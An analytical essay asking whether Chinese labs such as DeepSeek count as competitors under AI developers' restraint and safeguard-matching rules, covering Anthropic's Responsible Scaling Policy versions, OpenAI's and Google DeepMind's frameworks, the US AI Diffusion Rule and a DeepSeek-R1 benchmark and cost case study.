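# Whether Chinese AI labs count as rivals under rules of restraint at the AI frontier

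## What a restraint rule is and where rivals enter it

A restraint rule is an AI developer's commitment to limit what it trains or releases. Some rules concern only the developer's own models, such as a promise to release nothing that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Others depend on what competing developers have done. The simplest of these is a promise to match competitors without overtaking them.

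Suppose a company in San Francisco has made that promise and is holding back a strong model because no competitor has released one as good. Then a developer in China publishes a model of about the same strength, as many people thought DeepSeek had done with R1 in January 2025. May the San Francisco company now release its own?

A company's promise to match its rivals does not by itself settle whether Chinese labs count as rivals. If the company made the promise to avoid putting new capabilities into the world, they seem to count, since a capability that a Chinese lab has released is already out. If the company had a handful of American companies in mind and hoped they would all slow down together, the answer is less obvious.

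### The terms

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. The definition has to specify whether it covers released or internal models, because developers keep some models to themselves. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at cyberattacks. From then on, "as good as Anthropic's best" could refer to either Mythos Preview or the less capable models that Anthropic had released.

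The rival set is the group of developers whose models or conduct a restraint rule takes into account. A Chinese lab is an AI developer headquartered in mainland China, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) or Moonshot (Kimi). All three publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access through its own servers can later withdraw a model or tighten its filters, but nobody can recall an open-weight model because other people have copies on their own machines.

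Matching can refer to capabilities or safeguards. Capability matching is releasing a model about as capable as one a rival has already released. Safeguard matching is lowering one's own protections because a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. A company that answers a Chinese release with an equally strong model but keeps all its filters and monitoring has matched only capability. People who accept capability matching may well reject safeguard matching, so each needs its own argument.

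### The pledge that people attributed to Anthropic

Between about 2022 and 2024, many people who worked on AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. This promise is the best-known matching rule, though Anthropic may never have made it.

Anthropic's actions gave this some basis. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before its competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept the model for safety research. Anthropic explained its decision publicly in its March essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities and had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was smaller. This is the closest thing to a written matching rule from those years, but it describes one past decision.

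Readers immediately found the sentence ambiguous. One commenter on the Anthropic essay took it to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of any public model, and wondered whether Claude might be behind other companies' private models. The same commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front, so that its research remained relevant, but "not at the actual front".

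Stronger versions came from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had given him to understand that Anthropic was committed to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reported a more exact version from a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. According to Gwern, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the level before catching up.

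CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief in 2023 on costly signals, which are statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. In a case study on the release of language models, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic could arguably have seized the ChatGPT moment, and that releasing later had "real commercial consequences".

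The belief was tested in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Readers on the forum LessWrong first debated whether this was true, in the thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with OpenAI's original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and the November 2023 version beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Opus was probably better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the newer GPT-4 models had no published score on it.

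One commenter argued that Anthropic had misled people, because either Opus did not beat its peers and the announcement was misleading, or it did and the company had done what it had strongly implied it would not do. The commenter conceded that Anthropic had never, as far as they knew, publicly said it would hold back. But a leaked pitch deck apparently shown to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern saw no contradiction between that prediction and holding back, since a company can lead in the laboratory and still sell only its second-best model. Others doubted that anyone raises billions of dollars on that plan.

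Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave the fullest answer from the staff side, in the later discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic people did talk about thinking carefully about when to release, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", and that the rest was honest miscommunication passed from person to person. A critic replied that another employee had confidently called the understanding widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen the employee's words, thought the critic had misdescribed them. The two sides also disagreed about advertising. Some held that a company breaks such a promise when it publicly boasts of having advanced the state of the art, if not earlier, whatever the benchmarks show, because outsiders have little else to hold it to. Others were willing to dismiss the boast as ordinary marketing.

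Moskovitz and Gwern each spoke with Amodei and gave much the same account, so it is hard to dismiss entirely as rumour. Still, nobody has produced his exact words, and people who badly want a company to show restraint may mistake a statement of present intentions for a vow. At most, the evidence suggests that Anthropic let people believe it had made one. The company has since moved further from fixed promises. The critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summed up its 2026 safety policy as "no commitments, only statements of intent".

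None of the versions named the rivals. Gwern remembered "someone else", the CSET paper referred to another company, and Anthropic's own essay referred to the public state of the art. No public text specified whose models set the frontier, probably because everyone pictured the same few companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview from March 2022, the host tried to list the other companies aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and named DeepMind and OpenAI. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked about China in August 2023, Dario Amodei answered that the US was "substantially ahead", though Chinese developers were trying very hard to catch up. We therefore can't tell from this history whether a Chinese release would have freed Anthropic to match it. The history does suggest why the omission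 went unnoticed, and a short calculation makes the reason exact.

### The ceiling

Give every model m a capability score s(m), and call the rival set R. A matching rule then sets a ceiling C on what the developer may release:

C(R) = the highest s(m) among the models of the developers in R

The developer may release a model x if its score s(x) is no higher than C(R), the ceiling set by the rival models in R. R must exclude the developer's own models, because otherwise a leading company's last release would raise the ceiling for its next one. The word "meaningfully" in the version Moskovitz reported allows a small margin above the ceiling, and much of the dispute over Claude 3 was about the size of that margin and which test supplied the scores.

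If one more developer is added, and its best model scores k, the new ceiling is the larger of C(R) and k. The ceiling rises only if k is greater than C(R).

In an invented example, two US labs have released models that score 100 and 95, and a third US lab has promised to match its rivals' best model but not exceed it. A Chinese lab then releases a model that scores 85. The third lab's ceiling is 100 whether or not it counts the Chinese lab as a rival, so deciding whether the Chinese lab is "really" a competitor would not change what any of these labs may release.

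The Claude 3 thread contains a real example of this. One participant ran several models on 267 word-grouping puzzles from *The New York Times*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Claude 3 Opus scored 27.3, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 scored 10.7. On that test, Anthropic's ceiling would have been 31.0 whether or not Alibaba counted as a rival.

There are three situations in which membership does matter. The table gives invented numbers for each, with the ordinary case on top.

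| Situation | Best US rival | Second US rival | Chinese lab | Ceiling without the Chinese lab | Ceiling with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab trails | 100 | 95 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese lab leads | 100 | 95 | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| US labs have slowed, three years on | 112 | 107 | 115 | 112 | 115 |
| Only open-weight models count | 70 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 85 |

**The Chinese lab leads.** Here the third US lab gains five points of room if it counts the Chinese release. That can change if the rule also covers internal models. Suppose one of the US rivals has an unreleased model at 110. The Chinese lab then leads only among released models. A rule about released models has a ceiling of 105 with the Chinese lab and 100 without it, while a rule that includes internal models has a ceiling of 110 either way. The second rule is hard to apply, though, because a company seldom knows what unreleased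 models its competitors have.

Suppose all the US labs agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Their best model starts at 100 points and gains 4 a year, while the Chinese lab's best model starts at 85 and gains 10 a year. The 15-point gap shrinks by 6 points a year, so the Chinese lab draws level after two and a half years, at 110. If the US labs had frozen their releases at 100, it would have drawn level after a year and a half. Until the Chinese lab draws level, it makes no difference whether Chinese models count as rivals. Afterwards, a US lab that counts them may speed up again, while one that does not must keep to its slower pace as the Chinese lab pulls ahead.

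This is the awkward case for anyone who hopes that restraint will spread. While the US labs race each other, they set the ceiling themselves and the Chinese labs hardly matter to it. The more the US labs hold back, the sooner a Chinese release becomes the thing that decides how long they go on doing so. (The sum assumes that the Chinese lab keeps up its pace when the companies ahead of it slow down. If it lives partly off their work, it will slow too.)

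**The rule compares only some models.** A lab might promise to publish a model's weights only if equally capable weights are already available for download. This makes sense for a lab worried about misuse, since users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model. But the US models at 100 and 95 don't count if their makers offer them only through their own servers. If the best US open-weight model scores 70, the Chinese model at 85 raises the ceiling by 15 points, even though it trails the released frontier by the same amount. A rule might also compare only models that cost about the same to run, on the grounds that cheap models reach more people. A Chinese lab can then set the ceiling for cheap models while trailing in the expensive class.

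The formula so far applies only to capability matching. Safeguard matching needs a different one, because it depends on the weakest protection among comparable models, and a lab well behind the frontier can have the weakest protection. In the first row of the table, the third US lab might have a model at 80 with strict filters. Both US rivals also filter their models, so they give it no excuse to drop its own filters. But the Chinese lab's model at 85 is open-weight, and any user can remove its filters. If the third lab counts the Chinese lab as a rival, it has an excuse to drop its filters, even though its capability ceiling is still 100. It would have no such excuse for a model at 95, because the Chinese lab has nothing comparable.

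## Who counts as a competitor in the rules that exist

The promise attributed to Anthropic named no rivals, but several written policies mention competitors. No company policy discussed here defines a competitor by country, so on a plain reading a Chinese lab can be one. Most of these policies set out when a company may relax its safeguards, or stop delaying a model, because of what a rival has done. None of them caps a developer's capabilities at the level of its rivals' best model, as the attributed promise would have.

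### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, the older versions defined levels of capability, listed the safety and security measures that would keep risk acceptable at each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place.

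The 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor, like a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

This clause comes closer than any other company clause to singling out a foreign rival. But the exception required recklessness and imminent catastrophe, so DeepSeek would not have triggered it just by publishing a strong chatbot. An American company that met those conditions could also have triggered it, since the rogue state was only an example.

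Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the wider form. The exception now applied if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it required of itself, because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

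A Chinese lab could easily be such an actor, even without leading. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. An open-weight Chinese model might cross that threshold a year after Claude and still meet the condition, because anyone could remove its protections. The clause thus allowed safeguard matching, which critics reject even where they accept capability matching. It gave Anthropic no permission to match or exceed anyone's capabilities, since the policy had never limited Anthropic's capabilities based on those of rivals.

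### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, but the risk to society depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

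This reasoning applies to Chinese labs as much as to American ones. But even a lab with the weakest protections won't set the pace for others if its models are far enough behind, so Anthropic's worry applies only to careless rivals whose models are close in capability.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can largely automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. The industry recommendations are harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that using its models or stealing their weights won't make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its own staff, including the chief executive, cannot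 misuse the models to cause one, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic described its old promise as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates the contrast, given the exceptions of 2023 and 2024. An Anthropic employee made the same point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that earlier versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

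The larger change is in the burden of proof. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic was bound unless it could point to a dangerous actor without equivalent safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, its commitments to delay apply only when it has good evidence that its competitors are well behind or are behaving safely. If nobody outside a Chinese lab can tell whether it has a very strong internal model, Anthropic is now free of those commitments, whereas the same uncertainty would have left it bound in 2025.

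### When the new commitments apply

The commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026 and keeps the three scenarios from version 3.0. Neither version defines "competitor". Elsewhere, the policy uses "relevant competitors", "other relevant AI developers" and "frontier AI developers", also without defining them. The closest it comes to a test is whether a developer has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model.

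In February Anthropic called a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the threshold could be met in either of two ways. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research. The doubling must also look likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic compares the doubled speed with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

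These tests are hard to apply to another company. A benchmark score for a new Chinese model does not reveal how much of its research the lab has automated. Even Anthropic's position has been hard to establish. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If people with that much access could not settle the question for Anthropic, outsiders have little hope of settling it for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

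The question became a practical one on November 10, 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in a securities filing that day that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

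Appendix A covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the filing may already have triggered the commitments. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. The filing did not specify which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so it is hard to judge whether "imminently" applies.

### What a Chinese competitor changes

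The first scenario, which Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

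Suppose every American competitor is far behind and one Chinese lab is close. If the Chinese lab counts as a competitor, Anthropic lacks the clear evidence that would make this commitment require a delay. If the lab does not count, Anthropic must delay until it can make its safety argument, even while the lab catches up.

The length of the lag matters as well. Let L be the number of months until the Chinese lab has a highly capable model, and let S be the shortest lead that Anthropic regards as significant. If "soon" means within S months, the commitment can hold Anthropic back for at most L − S months. With a lag of nine months and a minimum lead of six, that is three months. With a lag of five months it is zero. The policy gives no figure for either "soon" or "a significant lead", so Anthropic in effect chooses S. (The sum assumes that the Chinese lab's arrival date does not move when Anthropic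 pauses.)

The standard of evidence is also higher for entering the scenario than for leaving it. The obligation begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads, but ends if Anthropic stops believing that it does. A credible rumour about a Chinese lab's next model might be enough to end it. The policy does not require Anthropic to look for better evidence, such as the number of chips the lab has.

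The second scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable frontier model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then at least match their overall protection, and delay its own models until it does. Although this commitment is about safeguards, a competitor's safeguards count only if it has such a model or soon will.

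If the only close competitor is Chinese, whether Anthropic is bound to that lab's standard depends on the lab's safety work and how much of it outsiders can check. A lab in Beijing could bind Anthropic by publishing a thorough safety case and admitting independent reviewers. If it did equally good work in private, Anthropic would not be bound, because it would lack strong evidence of that work.

Publishing weights makes the test even harder to pass. Anthropic's recommendations call for protecting weights against theft and modification, at roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. A lab that publishes its weights can't protect them this way, so it would have to show that the model stays safe no matter who uses it or how they modify it. This looks nearly impossible for a model that can do much of the work of AI research. A Chinese lab could still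 pass if it departed from its usual practice and kept its most capable models private.

Whether Chinese labs count as competitors also matters when American competitors are close. Suppose OpenAI and Google both have highly capable models with convincing safety arguments, and DeepSeek will soon have one without. If DeepSeek counts as a competitor, then not all competitors are safe, and Anthropic no longer has to match the two American companies. Otherwise, Anthropic must match them and delay until it can. A single careless lab can therefore release Anthropic from a standard that everyone else meets, and Anthropic has no partial version of the rule that would keep the careful companies bound to one another.

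Under "Anthropic in the lead", an additional competitor can only loosen Anthropic's obligations. Under "Competitors have strong safety measures", a careless lab removes the duty to match, while a lab with convincing safety arguments may raise the standard that Anthropic has to meet. "General upleveling", the last scenario, can only add to Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better than its own and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. One such competitor is enough, even if its model is not highly capable. If Alibaba invented a cheap and much better way of detecting misuse, counting Alibaba as a competitor would add to Anthropic's obligations. The duty is weak, though, because Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it catches up.

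When no scenario applies, Anthropic still has its own plan and its duty to publish reports on risk. It can also pause development whenever it sees fit. Anthropic said in April 2026 that this had always been true and that readers had asked for clearer wording. In version 3.4, it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios do not cover. A Chinese release therefore never obliges Anthropic to go ahead, though it can remove a specific obligation to wait.

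### Going ahead because others already have

The policy also covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems matter less given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This phrase includes systems whose makers are not competitors. A Chinese open-weight model fits it particularly well because its maker can no longer withdraw it. A model fits less well if a Chinese lab has only announced it, or if governments could still persuade the lab to hold it back.

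Anthropic may use such an argument even when the total risk from the industry's models is high. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

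These conditions concern both capability and safeguards, and they are easier to check than the scenarios in Appendix A. Anthropic has to put its comparison in a report, so readers can see whether a Chinese model affected the comparison. But Anthropic can redact the public version, so what readers see may have gaps. It has promised a full external review when a report covers highly capable models and the redactions are significant. Otherwise, it must arrange a public or private review if the trust asks for one.

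The policy treats other countries as more than a source of competitors. Anthropic asks governments to harmonise their rules so that national regulation does not become a race to the bottom, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats a call for coordination with China on AI safety. Anthropic also counts leading states among those who might steal a model's weights, unless a credible safety regime binds them. A Chinese developer could therefore be both a competitor whose conduct affects what Anthropic may do and a party Anthropic has to guard against.

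### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies revise their policies, so the date of each wording matters. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it required in an area if another frontier AI developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. The areas were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

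To make an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had arisen, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

None of these conditions depends on nationality. A Chinese lab with a model in the "High" class would almost certainly be a frontier developer for this purpose, even if its models trailed OpenAI's. An open-weight release would make the confirmation easier than usual, since OpenAI could download the model and test it. But the promise to remain more protective would then mean little, because almost any filter OpenAI kept would be stronger than safeguards that users can remove. The condition about overall risk would have to be the main constraint on OpenAI. Like Anthropic's 2024 clause, OpenAI's permits safeguard matching, or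 something just short of it, and does not address capability matching.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework argues that some protections do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether similar organisations adopt them too. This makes particular sense for the security of model weights, because guarding a model at great expense does little good if an equally dangerous one is available for download.

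Google DeepMind also defined the relevant group as organisations across the field, without mentioning country. A careless lab could therefore be a reason for it to do less, whether that lab was Chinese or American. Google DeepMind set no standard of proof and did not specify how many organisations had to decline before it could decline too, which left it the most discretion of the three companies.

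### An American export rule that followed the best open model

The clearest written example of a restriction that changes with rivals' capabilities is the US government's AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, published it in the Federal Register in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not restrict open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, presumably because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download better ones.

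This exemption depended only on capability and, on a plain reading, covered the best open-weight model from any country, so a Chinese lab could have raised the threshold for American exporters. The rule was meant largely to keep advanced AI from China, but withholding an American model achieves very little if a Chinese lab has already published a stronger one.

How soon this could have happened depends on how one measures power. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

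6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training used about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations set as the threshold. If models were compared by computing operations, V3 could not have raised the threshold, because closed models trained with so little computing already needed no licence. If they were compared by performance, an efficient Chinese model could in principle have overtaken an American one trained with far more computing, which would have allowed the American model to be exported without a licence. Nobody had to decide which measure applied, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it.

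In the table, the rows for Anthropic's delay scenarios show what releases the company from a commitment to wait.

| Text | Who counts | What must be shown | What is then permitted or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Recklessness likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Substantially looser restrictions, after consulting governments |
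| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem | It has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Lower safeguards, with public acknowledgement of the risk and a push for US regulation |
| Anthropic, 3.4: in the lead | Any competitor that may soon have a highly capable model | Nothing beyond a lack of clear evidence that all competitors are well behind | No delay under this commitment |
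| Anthropic, 3.4: strong safety measures | All competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will | Nothing beyond a lack of strong evidence that every one of them has contained the risk | No duty to match the careful competitors or to delay |
| Anthropic, 3.4: general upleveling | Any competitor | It has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
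| Anthropic, 3.4: marginal risk | Relevant competitors and other AI systems | A published comparison, the benefits of continuing, and Anthropic's advocacy | Going ahead despite high industry-wide risk, with approval from the board and trust if the argument is central |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier AI developer | It has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and adjusting would not meaningfully raise overall risk | Adjusted safeguards, publicly announced and still stronger than the other developer's |
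| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Similar organisations across the field | They have not adopted similar protections; no standard of proof | Google DeepMind may decline to adopt some protections itself |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | The maker of the most powerful open-weight model, in any country | The closed model is less powerful than that open-weight model | Export of the closed model's weights without the licence the rule would have required |

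## The DeepSeek-R1 release of January 2025 as a test

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Within about a week Nvidia's shares had fallen by roughly 17%, and many people believed that a Chinese lab had caught up with the American ones. On most readings, a Western lab that had promised only to match its rivals still could not have released more, because OpenAI had released an equally strong model in December. The lab could have released more under a rule that counts only open-weight models, since R1 was much stronger than the models people could already download.

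### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, the language model it had published in December 2024. It had trained V3 in the usual way, mostly by having it predict text from web pages and books. To make R1, DeepSeek added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version called R1-Zero, which had only this second stage on top of V3's base model. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then checked the final result against a known solution, or ran the code against a set of tests. Nobody graded the reasoning. The training compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

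advantage = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the training makes answers like the right ones more likely. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for laying out its answers correctly, which cancels out here if all 16 do so.)

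Over 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand readable worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's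 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

R1 followed other models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024. By December 20, the programmer Simon Willison could list similar models in *Live blog* (2024) from Alibaba (QwQ), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) and DeepSeek itself, which had shown an early version of R1.

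### R1's scores beside o1 and o3

Willison was reporting that day on an OpenAI event announcing o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI showed o3's scores and invited outside safety researchers to test it, but did not release it. So when R1 came out a month later, o1 was the best reasoning model released and o3 was the best announced.

The table's figures for V3, R1 and o1 come from Guo and colleagues, and those for o3 come from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. Codeforces is a programming contest website that gives competitors chess-style ratings. SWE-bench Verified measures the percentage of 500 real faults in software projects that a model repairs.

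| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 | o3 (announced only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | no figure |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 87.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 | 2727 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 71.7 |

R1 and o1 are close enough that their order depends on which figures one uses. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. But OpenAI's charts at the December event showed o1 scoring 83.3% on AIME and 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, which would put it ahead of R1 on both.

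The Codeforces ratings are even less reliable. OpenAI's December chart rated o1 at 1891, while its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rated it at 1673. That paper simulated contests from the site's top division, whereas DeepSeek used the division below. The gap between o1 and o3 remains despite these differences, since the same paper rated an early version of o3 at 2724.

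R1 trailed o1 more clearly on some other tests. It answered 30.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, against 47.0% for o1, and scored 53.3% on Aider, a code-editing test, against 61.7% for o1. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October without a reasoning stage, beat both models on SWE-bench Verified with 50.8%, but scored only 16.0% on AIME.

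Broader measures also put R1 near the top of the released models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *o3-mini* page lists o1 at 141 and R1 at 139. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 on January 24, after the site corrected for style. R1 had roughly matched the best released models, but on the tests with percentage scores for o3, it was 16 to 23 percentage points behind o3, which OpenAI had built but not yet released.

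### What the $6 million covers

Much of the excitement was about money. The figure of about $6 million, which commentators often attached to R1, is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, nearly all of it for the first stage of training, and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1's own training stages, including the work on R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Including the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, the total was about $5.9 million.

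That figure covers the final training runs. It leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and failed runs, and it uses a rental price for the chips instead of the cost of buying them. For R1, it also leaves out trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips. Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" for reasons like these, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

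Many people compared $6 million, the cost of a single DeepSeek training run, with the billions in American companies' entire budgets. In his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion.

Amodei thought V3's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of a year before, and he counted that as another factor of two. A training run eight times cheaper would then fit the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure within his range, V3 was only about five times cheaper.

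The saving looks larger when V3 is compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results. DeepSeek may therefore have been far more efficient than Meta but not far ahead of Anthropic.

These costs don't affect a matching rule, which compares only what models can do, but they do bear on how unusual R1 was. If a company with a strong base model could add good reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars, others would soon do so. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could produce good reasoning models because all of them had spent so little on the second stage of training. He expected it to pass as spending rose.

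### How far behind DeepSeek was

Amodei described V3 as "a model close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 less interesting, because R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1.

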